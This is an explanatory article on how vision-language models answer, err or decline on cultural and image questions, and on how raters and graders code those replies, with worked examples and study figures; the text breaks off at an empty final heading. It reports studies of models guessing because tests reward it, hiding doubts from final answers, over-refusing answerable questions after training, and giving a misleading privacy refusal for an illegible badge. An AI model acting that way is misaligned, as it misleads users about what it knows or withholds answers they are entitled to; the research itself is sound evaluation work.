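# How vision-language models answer, err or decline on open questions, and how human raters code their responses

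## What it means for a vision-language model to answer, err or decline

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes an image and some text and replies in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. When a question has a factual answer, the model may answer correctly, answer incorrectly or give no answer. Researchers sort replies into these groups to estimate how many such questions a model can answer correctly and how far users can rely on it. The results depend on the sorting rules, which differ between studies.

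### From image to reply

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides the typical vision-language model into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. A language model writes the reply, and a connecting mechanism lets it use the visual tokens as it writes. Much of the image's detail is lost in this process. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages these down to 256 visual tokens. To tell one kind of coffee pot from another, the model has to rely on the detail kept in those 256 tokens.

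The reply comes out one token at a time, a token here being a word or part of a word. At each step the language model computes

*p*(next token | image, question, tokens written so far)

for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. "I don't know" comes out of this procedure in the same way as "Paris" does. Nothing in it requires the model to establish that it has an answer before it starts writing one.

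Researchers can ask a question with or without answer options. Options make scoring simple, because the model's choice is either right or wrong, but they also help the model. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test that relies mainly on closed formats, acknowledges that a model may succeed by eliminating implausible options. The help can be large. When *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) withheld the videos that its questions were about, models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy. Some of that is luck, and the rest must come from the wording of the questions and options. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge in African languages, therefore includes a format without options to avoid hints from the answer set. Ordinary users also rarely supply options, and *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) gives this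 mismatch as its reason for running open tests as well. A list of four answers also usually leaves a model no way to decline.

Without options the model produces a free-form response, a reply in its own words. Somebody then has to decide what the reply amounts to.

### One question, four replies

A cultural question has an answer that is common knowledge in one country or community but little known outside it. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Nayak, Jain and colleagues (2024) collected 2,378 such questions from 11 countries by asking annotators for questions that people from their own culture would find easy and outsiders would find hard. One photograph shows a woman preparing coffee in Ethiopia, and the question is what the instrument she is using is called. The reference answer, written in advance for judging replies, is "jebena", the traditional Ethiopian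 coffee pot.

Suppose four models reply to it. The first writes "She is using a jebena", which is correct. The second incorrectly writes "She is using a dallah", the name of an Arabian coffee pot. The third writes "I can't tell what this pot is called." This is an abstention, a response that gives no answer, for whatever reason. The fourth writes "It may be a jebena, though I'm not sure." This is a hedged answer because it names the pot but also expresses doubt.

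Even the first two categories are not sharply defined. A model might write "a traditional Ethiopian coffee pot", which is true and would satisfy many people in conversation. But Nayak and colleagues told their annotators to prefer precise local terms, such as "naan" over "Indian bread", and the reply falls short of that standard. A correct answer would also fail a simple text match if the reference list omitted its spelling. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which deals with text-only models, warns that a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination, since the reply may be a valid answer missing from the list. This problem especially affects cultural questions, which may assume one local reading where several exist. As *Jako Tako or Fluent?* points out, a correct but less typical answer then counts as an error.

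The hedged answer is harder to classify. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) counts hedged answers as attempts. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in text-only models, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty, and classes a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess as partial abstention. So the fourth model answered correctly under the first scheme and partly declined under the second. Human raters settle such cases with a codebook, a set of written rules for assigning replies to categories.

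### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers often call wrong replies hallucinations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) divides these into faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input (here, the image), and factuality hallucinations, which conflict with established knowledge of the world.

A reply can fit the photograph but make a false claim about the world, or fit the world but misdescribe the photograph. "The pot is a jebena, which Brazilian potters invented" describes the pot correctly but gives it a false origin, which nothing in the photograph contradicts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists this pattern, a correct description joined to a false or unverifiable claim, as a separate type. If the woman in the photograph were pouring from a steel kettle instead, "She is pouring coffee from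 a jebena" would describe what many Ethiopians do but not what the picture shows. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) is about errors of this second kind, where an interpretation suits the culture but the image does not support it.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest image-based definition of a hallucination, which is content that the image contradicts or fails to support. Its annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, even though the claim may be true. They do not mark "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

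That rule works for the questions Mickus and colleagues chose, which concern things visible in the picture, but it works badly for cultural questions. Another question in Nayak and colleagues' collection asks where in Ethiopia the item in the image was first discovered, and the reference answer is "Kaffa". The item is presumably coffee, and no photograph of coffee shows where it was first found. Raters who applied the rule literally would mark the correct answer as a hallucination. A hallucination rate from an image-based study therefore cannot be used as the share of false answers to cultural questions.

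Researchers also disagree on where the border lies. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, which they classify as a factuality error because the look of famous landmarks is common knowledge. Mickus and colleagues have a category for things that are present in the image but wrongly identified, which would cover both this mistake and "dallah".

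Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether a false claim counts when the model expresses doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which is about text models, limits the term to cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". By that definition, the wrong answer "It may be a dallah, though I'm not sure" is arguably not a hallucination. Mickus and colleagues tell annotators to leave the words of doubt unmarked and judge the underlying claim, so by their definition it is a hallucination.

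### Misreading the picture and not knowing the fact

To answer a question such as "Where is this insect native to?", a model has to recognise the insect and then recall a fact about it, and it can fail at either step. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a related distinction from an earlier test, HallusionBench, between replies in which the model's prior knowledge overrides what the image shows and those in which the model misperceives the image.

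In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how often each step causes errors. They first removed every question that any of their models could answer from a blank white image. Then they tested whether the model recognized the thing in the image. To pass, it had to say yes to the thing's real name and no to three false names. If it passed and still got the original question wrong, they asked again with the name written into the question.

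Two examples show the difference between misidentifying what an image shows and getting a fact about it wrong. One model, asked in what country a palace complex stood, replied "In Beijing". The complex was Mukden Palace in Shenyang, which the model had mistaken for the Forbidden City. Both cities are in China, so a lenient rater might have accepted the reply. In the other example, the model confirmed that the image showed a Pale Tussock Moth but gave its native range as the East Coast of North America. The moth is native to Asia and Europe.

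Four open models failed to recognise the subject in 6 to 26 per cent of questions about plant and animal species and 9 to 23 per cent of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Missing facts were a more common problem. In 51 to 64 per cent of the species questions and about 37 per cent of the others, the models passed the recognition test but answered wrongly even when given the subject's name. In 13 to 21 per cent of questions in both collections, the models failed on the original question but succeeded once it included the name, which shows that they had the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture alone.

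These shares come from fairly small models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a deliberately hard set of questions. They may also overstate how often models lack facts rather than fail to recognize what is in the image. Answering yes to "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?" is easier than naming the moth, and Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the check while recognizing the subject too coarsely.

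For the coffee pot, the two steps are nearly the same, because the name is the answer. A model that writes "dallah" may have detected the spout, the handle and the woman's dress and lack only the Ethiopian word. Calling this error a failure of vision would be misleading, even though it would show up in a recognition test.

### Why a model may decline

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. With images, it helps to split the query into the picture and the question, making four groups, since the picture can be at fault even when the question is sensible.

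The model may lack the knowledge, as when the pot is in plain view but the model has no name for it. The image may lack the evidence, as when the woman's arm hides the pot. Evidence can be lacking to different degrees. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) found in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that models abstained when the evidence was absent but tried to work out an answer when it was merely degraded or contradictory. The question may be faulty. It might ask what the man beside her is drinking when there is no man, or use a description too vague to pick anything out. A policy may also forbid the answer. If the user asks who the woman is, some models will not name a person from a photograph, however famous. Abstaining for this reason is a policy refusal.

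A model's reply often does not show why it declined. Shown a street photograph of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg and asked for their names, GPT-4.1 apologised and said it could not help. Claude Sonnet 4 described two people walking and said it could not identify them, which could reflect a policy, a blurred photograph or a lack of knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash named both correctly. Suresh and colleagues therefore sort refusals by the reason stated: insufficient evidence, safety, or no particular reason. They add that a refusal does not establish that the model recognised the gap in the evidence. The reasons may also differ inside the model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two small text-only models had partly separate internal representations for declining because of a faulty query, missing knowledge or values.

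Instructions can make it even harder to tell why a model declined. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt told models to respond "unanswerable" if, among other things, "the answer requires knowledge not present in the image". Every cultural question requires such knowledge, so a model that followed this instruction would decline to name the jebena even if it knew what it was.

When the photograph is clear, the question is sound and has a known answer, and no policy applies, three of the four reasons for abstaining are ruled out. Missing knowledge is then the natural explanation, but it may not be the full one.

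### Calibrated uncertainty and missing knowledge

A model may decline to name the pot out of calibrated uncertainty that arises because it has not learned the word. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers in which it has 70 per cent confidence should be correct. If a well-calibrated model has not learned the word, its confidence in any particular name should be low, which is a good reason to decline. Showing that a model lacked the answer therefore doesn't by itself show whether it is well calibrated.

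One question is whether the model lacks the answer. Another is whether lacking the answer makes it decline more often.

Two models can know the same amount and decline equally often, even if only one of them declines because it does not know the answer. Suppose that each model takes the same 100 questions, knows the answers to 60, and declines 20, and that guesses never succeed. The first model declines only questions it cannot answer, so it gives 60 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The second declines at random. On average, 8 of its abstentions fall among the 40 questions it cannot answer and 12 among the 60 it can, which leaves 48 correct answers and 32 wrong ones. Those 12 abstentions are cases of over-abstention, which means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. A rater who looked only at the abstentions would have a hard time telling the two models apart.

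A model that writes "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article. But the model's abstentions carry no information. To avoid rewarding this behavior, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, pair each task the model should carry out with a near-identical one it should leave alone, and give credit only for getting both right. They tested tool-using agents, not models answering questions about images, but the same reasoning applies. They also found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to do the tasks.

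OpenAI makes a similar point with a text example. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. On that view, the hard cases involve partial knowledge, such as when a model has encountered the word "jebena" a few times and only weakly associates it with the pot. The facts that Vo and colleagues could elicit only by naming the subject present a different difficulty. The model has the answer but can't retrieve it from the photograph, and declining would also be reasonable there.

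Confidence also varies by degree, so a model that must either answer or fully abstain needs a threshold below which it says "I don't know". Training may set that threshold in the wrong place. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A model shaped by such tests could estimate its chances accurately and still answer every question, which would make its replies look overconfident.

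## How human raters define and apply the categories

Human raters usually see a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and assign the response to a category. This is easy when the reference answer is "jebena" and the response is "She is using a jebena". Codebooks matter for harder cases, such as refusals, hedged answers, answers that are true but vague, and right answers that also include something false. Researchers have written quite different rules for these cases, often because they were asking different kinds of question.

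### Four yes-or-no judgements

Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, asked native speakers of Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian to write cultural questions about their own countries. As a rough guide, at least 10,000 people should know the answer. The writers worked from Wikipedia pages and could also write a question about a page's photograph. These questions ask who or what the photograph shows, such as the singer Karel Kryl, a Slovak cave or the Ukrainian dish banosh. The team checked every question, rejected 22 per cent and kept about 3,900, about 1,100 of them with an image. Each question exists in the local language and in English.

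Five models answered the text questions and five answered the image questions, all in free-form text. Two native speakers then independently judged each answer on four criteria.

The main category is correctness. The rater compares the answer with the reference answer and uses their own judgement to decide whether it is right. A minor hallucination does not make an answer incorrect if the meaning is substantially unchanged. For truthfulness, the rater decides whether everything in the answer is objectively true, even if it fails to answer the question. For relevance, the answer must contain only what the question asked for and be specific enough. For coherence, the answer must be grammatical and in the right language, whether or not it is factually correct.

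Suppose a model is asked who the singer in the photograph is and answers "Karel Kryl, from Prague". Kryl came from Kroměříž, so the answer fails on truthfulness, but it should pass on correctness because the question was only who he is. The answer "a Czech singer" is true but should fail on relevance because it is too general. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether it is also incorrect, since the codebook covers over-general answers under relevance and leaves correctness to the rater.

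Raters mark a refusal as not true, even though "I don't know who this is" may be an accurate report. The rule presumably exists to stop a model that refuses everything from getting full marks for truthfulness. But a refusal and a false name are both labelled "not correct, not true", so nobody can tell from the labels which one the model produced. The text-only test SimpleQA, by contrast, has a separate grade for questions that a model does not attempt.

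An answer meets a criterion only if both raters say that it does. This rule affects every score.

The raters spent 106 hours on this work. If they judged each answer separately, each rater took roughly ten seconds per answer, which may be enough for short answers that consist mostly of a name.

### What the rules do to the scores

Libovický and colleagues report a permissive score, which requires only correctness, and a strict one, which requires all four criteria. The table gives both scores, as percentages of all questions, for the best text model and the best image model whose answers the raters judged, which were Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout respectively.

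| Questions about | Asked in | Text, correct | Text, all four | Images, correct | Images, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | Czech | 58.7 | 53.4 | 14.6 | 11.1 |
| Czechia | English | 52.5 | 44.7 | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| Slovakia | Slovak | 46.2 | 40.8 | 23.7 | 20.3 |
| Slovakia | English | 45.8 | 40.4 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Ukraine | Ukrainian | 51.9 | 46.2 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Ukraine | English | 47.8 | 43.1 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

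The gap between text and image questions is large, but the table exaggerates it by comparing two different models. On the text questions in the local languages, Llama 4 Scout got 39.2 per cent right for Czechia, 34.1 for Slovakia and 49.6 for Ukraine, still much better than it did with images. The questions also differed, so this comparison does not test vision alone. The models in the table are open models from 2024 and 2025, and commercial models of the time did much better. On a separate set of Czech image questions, scored by an automated grader, GPT-5 answered 46.5 per cent correctly, against 18.7 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

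The strict rules lowered the best text model's score by about five to eight points. Some weaker models lost much more, and for different reasons. Mistral 7B, answering questions about Czechia in English, got 24.3 per cent correct. This fell to 20.9 per cent when answers also had to be true, and to 9.6 per cent when they had to be relevant as well. So more than half of its correct and true answers either included things nobody had asked for or gave the wrong level of detail. Llama 3.2 11B, answering Slovak questions about images, fell from 12.7 per cent to 0.8 per cent when coherence was the only added requirement. It had apparently identified the right thing in 15 of 118 answers, but both raters accepted the grammar and language of only one of those 15.

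The scoring rule can also change which model looks better. On English questions about Ukraine, Mistral 7B beat EuroLLM 9B by 29.4 per cent to 26.8 when answers only had to be correct. When they had to meet all four criteria, EuroLLM won by 21.3 to 14.8. Both rankings are valid, but correctness is probably the better measure of what the models have learned, and the four-criteria score is more useful for choosing a model for a quiz app.

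The Czech and Slovak image scores may understate the models' knowledge because they also reflect refusals. Portraits make up between 23 and 31 per cent of the images, depending on the country. Libovický and colleagues noticed that models often refused to answer questions about faces in the Czech and Slovak sets, even though the people were public figures. In the Ukrainian set, models scored better on faces than on any other category of image. A model that recognised Karel Kryl but declined to name him for policy reasons got the same marks as one that mistook him for another singer.

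### How often two raters agree

Researchers usually report the agreement between two raters as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

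Suppose two raters judge 100 responses. They both label 45 "correct" and another 45 "incorrect", but disagree on the remaining 10, of which each rater labels five "correct". They agree on 90 per cent. Each says "correct" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.80.

Now suppose the model is much worse. Both raters mark 5 responses "correct" and 85 "incorrect", and again split on 10, five each way. They still agree on 90 per cent. But each now marks only a tenth of the responses "correct", so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Kappa has nearly halved, even though the raters disagree as often as before. A low kappa on a test that models mostly fail is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how rare the correct answers were.

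Libovický and colleagues found high agreement overall, with an average kappa of .84 for correctness and .86 for truthfulness. Agreement was lower for coherence (.80) and relevance (.70), which they attributed to those judgements being more subjective. It was also much lower in one case that these averages don't show.

| Questions about | Asked in | Correct, text | Correct, images | True, text | True, images |
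|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | Czech | .91 | .65 | .90 | .83 |
| Czechia | English | .90 | .58 | .86 | .85 |
| Slovakia | Slovak | .90 | .90 | .88 | .91 |
| Slovakia | English | .90 | .91 | .85 | .91 |
| Ukraine | Ukrainian | .84 | .91 | .83 | .83 |
| Ukraine | English | .78 | .90 | .79 | .82 |

Agreement on the correctness of answers about Czech images was only .65 in Czech and .58 in English, while every other figure for correctness is .78 or higher. In the main text, Libovický and colleagues do not explain the drop.

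The rarity of correct answers may be part of the reason. On average, the five models answered only 8.7 per cent of the Czech image questions correctly when asked in Czech, which is close to the second example above. But models also did badly on Slovak images, where agreement between the raters reached .90.

Another possible explanation is that many answers were true but too general, and one rater accepted them while the other did not. This would explain why the Czech raters agreed well on whether the answers about images were true (.83 and .85), but poorly on whether they were correct, and worse still on whether they were relevant (.55 and .47). About 60 per cent of the Czech image questions concern geography, where a model can easily give the region but not the town, or write "a castle in Bohemia" when the reference answer names the castle. This is a guess, and confirming it would require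 the individual ratings.

Disagreement between the raters makes the scores less certain as well as lower, because an answer counts as correct only if both raters accept it. If the two Czech raters said "correct" equally often, and if the kappa of .65 covers all five models together, they disagreed on about 8 per cent of the answers. Either rater alone would have accepted about 12.5 per cent of the answers, but both accepted only 8.7 per cent. Some of the apparent difficulty of the Czech images may therefore come from requiring both raters to agree.

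### When declining is the right response

Every question in that collection has an answer, so marking a refusal as a failure at least makes sense. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead generated 600 artificial images that lack the thing being asked about, such as a clock without hands or a name badge with illegible text. A response that reads out a name from such a badge cannot be right. Their raters therefore coded a response as a hallucination if it made up a specific name, number or identity, and as non-hallucinatory if it refused, admitted that the information was missing or expressed "appropriate uncertainty".

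A refusal counts against the model in one codebook and in its favour in the other. The rules don't conflict, since the raters were judging different kinds of question, but a failure rate from one study is not comparable with a hallucination rate from the other.

Hong and colleagues tested whether pressure in a prompt's wording makes models invent things. They wrote five versions of each request. The mildest is "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No." The second politely asks the model to attempt a transcription, the third tells it to transcribe accurately, and the fourth says the model is required to do so. The harshest demands the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Three open models of seven or eight billion parameters (MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL) each gave 3,000 responses.

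According to the human coding, hallucinations rose sharply from the first level to the second in all three models. They fell at a later step in each model, from the second level to the third in Qwen3-VL, from the third to the fourth in Qwen2-VL, and from the fourth to the fifth in MiniCPM-V. Hong and colleagues conclude that a forceful tone can trigger refusals that milder wording does not.

The first rise may not reflect tone alone, because the mildest prompt asks whether a name is visible and the others ask for the name. A model that correctly answers "No" to the first may still attempt an answer when asked for the name. The later falls are better evidence about tone, since the request stays nearly the same from the second level on, although the published examples of the harshest prompt mistakenly ask for "the name on the clock" where the others ask for the time.

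The coding also makes the falls in hallucination hard to explain. At the harshest prompt level, one model replied that it could not disclose the name on the badge because doing so might compromise privacy and security. The badge had no legible name. Raters following the codebook would count this reply as non-hallucinatory because it is a refusal, yet it implies that there is a name to protect and does not show that the model noticed the blur. A reply of "the text is illegible" would get the same code, even though it correctly identifies the problem. If most of the extra refusals were like the privacy reply, the harsher prompts made the models more guarded without making them better at recognising what they could not see.

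Hedged guesses are also hard to code. When asked to try to read a watch, one model wrote that glare distorted the display but that it seemed to show approximately 3:13. This response expresses uncertainty, which is acceptable under the codebook, but it also invents a specific time, which is not. Hong and colleagues also had a language model score the severity of each response from 1 to 5. On that scale, a hedged or fragmentary guess gets a 3, which they describe as emerging hallucination. The same response could therefore count as acceptable on one measure and as a partial failure on the other. The human raters settled their disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how many raters there were or how often they disagreed.

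### A category for partial abstention

An obvious way to deal with hedged guesses is to add a middle category, as Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did for text-only models in *AbstentionBench*. They count a response as an abstention if it refrains from answering the question directly. This includes saying "I don't know", clearly stating uncertainty, answering only part of the question, and correcting a false assumption. For example, if a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, "Leopards don't have wings" is an abstention.

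Three of the researchers independently labelled 300 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as a full abstention, a partial abstention or no abstention, then met to discuss any disagreements and settle on a label. They had chosen the responses to include a mix of abstentions and direct answers, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common partial abstention is. They used the labels to check an automated grader, which matched them 88 per cent of the time and labelled the remaining responses.

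That grader outputs only yes or no, so partial abstentions must have counted as one or the other. The paper does not specify which, but the broad definition suggests that they counted as abstentions. If so, the raters drew a distinction that the final scores do not use, and a model that adds caveats to everything will look good at abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, because they leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. They also included questions with answers. Their main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained when it should. They then compared two reasoning models, which write out a chain of working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The study's best-known result is that reasoning training reduced recall by an average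 of 24 percentage points. Recall fell from .66 to .46 for the model based on Llama 3.3 70B and from .71 to .43 for the one based on Qwen2.5 32B. Accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly, from .78 to .81 and from .75 to .80 respectively.

The evidence does not quite show that reasoning models are worse at noticing when they cannot answer, because by default the grader saw only the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the grader the chain of working, it found more expressions of uncertainty. Recall rose, while precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, fell. The models had therefore often written down a doubt and then left it out of the answer. These doubts don't help a user who reads only the answer, but they are important evidence about whether the model can detect that it is likely to be wrong.

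The set-up may also have contributed. The researchers cut off the models' reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and added a cue such as "Final Answer" to make them finish. Such a cue may discourage caveats. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that had no matching ordinary model available, scored .66, about the same as many models without reasoning training. The finding rests on two pairs of models, both now old. It is good evidence that training for correct answers can reduce expressed uncertainty, but weaker evidence about reasoning models in general.

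### Marking the false words

The codebooks described so far give one label, or one set of labels, to a whole response. A long response may contain ten true statements and one false one, and a single label can't show which statement is false. Mickus and colleagues had raters highlight the exact words that were wrong. For each highlighted span, the rater chose one of five labels: something invented, something present but wrongly described, misread text, a wrong count, or other. Three people rated each of 20,000 responses in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models produced most of the responses, but humans wrote 400 with deliberate mistakes, which were then translated into the other three languages for a total of 1,600.

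Highlighting gives more detail, but raters find it harder to agree on. In one French example, a model was asked what the black sheep in a picture was doing, and replied in two sentences that it was grazing with its head down. All three raters found a hallucination and labelled it an invention. But one highlighted the whole response, another two long stretches, and the third four shorter phrases. All three included the words for "black sheep". Mickus and colleagues kept all three versions and recorded the share of raters who had marked each stretch of text, which preserves the disagreement that a consensus meeting would have removed.

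They measured agreement separately on whether there was a hallucination, what type it was and where it was. For the first, they chose a statistic that does not depend on how common hallucinations are. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at one half, so both numerical examples above would score .80. This suited them because they wanted to compare sets of responses with very different error rates. Their figures are therefore not on the same scale as those of Libovický and colleagues.

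Raters agreed most on responses written by humans and least on a random sample of model responses. This is to be expected, because the human writers deliberately included one mistake of a known type, while models make vaguer mistakes that are easier to miss. Raters who agree closely on responses written for a test may still disagree on ordinary model output.

The scheme has no label for declining. Raters mark only what is false or unsupported, so "I can't tell what this is" should end up unmarked, just like a correct answer. Counting unmarked responses as correct would therefore give the wrong accuracy figure.

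### When the rater does not know

Raters sometimes cannot tell whether a response is correct. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label each sentence of model-written image captions as correct, incorrect or unknown. The researchers chose whole sentences over exact spans because they thought judgements about spans were more subjective. "Unknown" was for sentences the rater could not judge, for example because the object was too small to make out or because the sentence described a smell or the wind.

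This label means that the model made a definite statement and the person checking it could not tell whether it was true. It does not mean that the model abstained. Saito and colleagues excluded these sentences and based their results on the remaining 104,300 or so, of which about 16,800 were incorrect. Their reported hallucination rate of 6.5 per cent for GPT-5 is therefore a percentage of the sentences that a human could judge.

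If a caption for a photograph of a forest mentions the smell of pine, Mickus and colleagues' raters should mark the mention as a hallucination, since the image cannot support it. Saito and colleagues' scheme excludes such sentences from the count. A model that often writes atmospheric descriptions would therefore score worse under the first rule but might not be penalized at all under the second.

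For cultural questions, raters could also use an "unknown" label when they cannot judge the answer themselves. A rater from outside the culture may not know whether the model has named a garment or a dish correctly. Libovický and colleagues avoided this problem by employing native speakers and supplying a reference answer. Without either, an honest rater would often have to choose "unknown", and a study that counted those cases as the model's abstentions would actually be reporting how often its raters did not know the answer.

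### An illustration: one photograph, seven responses

In this invented example, a photograph shows a woman in a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress, and the question is what her clothing is called. The reference answer is "hanbok". Seven models respond, and the table shows how their responses are coded under five rules.

The first two columns follow Libovický and colleagues' permissive and strict scores. The third adapts Hong and colleagues' rule, with "yes" meaning the response commits to a false name. The fourth shows whether Mickus and colleagues' raters should highlight anything, and the last uses Kirichenko and colleagues' three labels.

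| Response | Correct | All four criteria | False name | False words marked | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A hanbok." | yes | yes | no | no | none |
| "A kimono." | no | no | yes | yes | none |
| "Traditional Asian clothing." | no | no | no | no | none |
| "I can't tell what this is called." | no | no | no | no | full |
| "It may be a hanbok, but I'm not certain." | yes | yes | no | no | partial |
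| "A hanbok, a garment first made in the 1950s." | yes | no | no | yes | none |
| "A hanbok or a kimono." | no | no | no | yes | partial |
| Total | 3 yes | 2 yes | 1 yes | 3 yes | 1 full, 2 partial |

The accuracy of the same seven responses is 43 per cent if they only have to be correct and 29 per cent if they must meet all four criteria. The hallucination rate, as a share of all seven, is 14 per cent using the third column and 43 per cent using the fourth. The abstention rate is 14 per cent if partial abstentions are left out and 43 per cent if they are counted.

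Several of these codes are open to argument. "Traditional Asian clothing" is true, and a rater might call it correct and then mark it down for relevance. If both raters did so, the permissive accuracy would rise to 57 per cent, but if only one did, it would stay at 43 per cent. None of the codebooks has a clear rule for an answer that gives two candidates when only one is right. The codes in the table depend on the assumptions that "A hanbok or a kimono" does not count as correct, that the "or" expresses enough uncertainty to keep the answer out of the third column, and that "kimono" is still a false description of what the woman is wearing. The false date is not counted in the third column because the question was not about the date.

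Hedged answers matter most for deciding whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. "It may be a hanbok, but I'm not certain" is a success in the first column, where the doubt makes no difference, but a partial abstention on an answerable question in the last column, which makes the model look too cautious. A rater who recorded the answer and the doubt separately could check whether the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong, which is impossible with a single label for both.

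## Where automated graders disagree with human raters

Human coding is slow, so researchers usually leave most of it to an automated grader. The raters in CUS-QA took roughly ten seconds per response. At that pace, one person would need about 167 hours to code the 60,000 responses that the fully trained models produced in one recent study.

The simplest grader is a program that searches for refusal phrases such as "I don't know" or "I can't tell". It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result. But it would miss "The woman's arm hides too much of the pot to name it", an abstention that contains no stock phrase, and it would flag "I can't tell how old it is, but this is a jebena", a correct answer. Researchers can instead give a language model the response and a written rubric, sometimes with the question, the reference answer or the image. This kind of grader can code both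 of those replies correctly, but it makes other mistakes, and researchers can only find out how many by having people code some of the same responses.

### Training models to decline

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) studied a failure called a mirage, in which a model answers as if a blank or unrelated image showed what the question is about. They paired each question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as a different chest X-ray) and a wrong one from another domain. The questions came from ten existing collections, many of them about medical images and documents. They trained models on 3,000 of these questions to answer when the image was right and otherwise give a fixed refusal, such as "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank."

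On 1,000 new questions, training reduced the mirage rate (here, mirages as a share of all responses to black and wrong images) in all 15 runs, from between 45 and 88 per cent to between 3 and 18 per cent. The ten models also became more reluctant to answer when the image was right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally failed to answer 2.6 per cent of such questions. After training, it failed to answer an average of 14.8 per cent over four runs, with a range of 3.5 to 25 per cent. The wrong images seem to have been essential. When the researchers instead taught the same refusal sentence using unanswerable questions about the right images, the mirage rate was 77 per cent, higher than the original model's 45 per cent on the same test.

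All of these rates come from automated graders, which Ahmed and colleagues checked in unusual detail.

### Refusal phrases and hedged answers

A smaller preliminary version of the study, with 390 test questions, compared text matching with a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The text match counted a response as a decline only if it was one of the trained refusal sentences or began with their shared opening words. For the fully trained model, text matching worked as well as GPT-5.5. The two methods agreed on all 390 responses to the right images. The text match also found 1,060 declines among the 1,170 responses to black and wrong images, and GPT-5.5 classified none of those declines as mirages. The task was easy because the fully trained model always gave either a trained refusal sentence or an answer, never a hedge.

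The original model wrote refusals in its own words, and the trained sentences matched none of them. A fixed list of common refusal phrases, which the researchers used only for description, matched 491 of the 1,170 responses to black and wrong images, while GPT-5.5 found 583 that acknowledged a problem with the image. When the image was right, the list matched 58 responses, but GPT-5.5 classed only 7 responses as abstentions, so at least 51 of the matches were answers that happened to contain refusal wording.

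Many of the original model's responses were hedged answers, which gave a substantive answer but also acknowledged a problem. GPT-5.5 recorded these two features separately. For wrong images from another domain, 59.5 per cent of responses gave a substantive answer and 65.9 per cent acknowledged a problem. Those figures total 125.4 per cent, so at least a quarter of the responses did both. The same calculation for all three kinds of unsuitable image gives at least 211 hedged answers out of 1,170, or 18 per cent.

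A phrase search labels each of these an abstention or an answer depending on whether it contains a listed phrase. The GPT-5.5 rubric treats them more consistently, but its rules depend on the image. If the image is black or wrong, a response that acknowledges the problem does not count as a mirage unless it also describes the missing subject as if it were visible. If the image is right, a hedged answer counts as an answer. A model that hedged every response could therefore do well on both measures.

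### A grader without the picture

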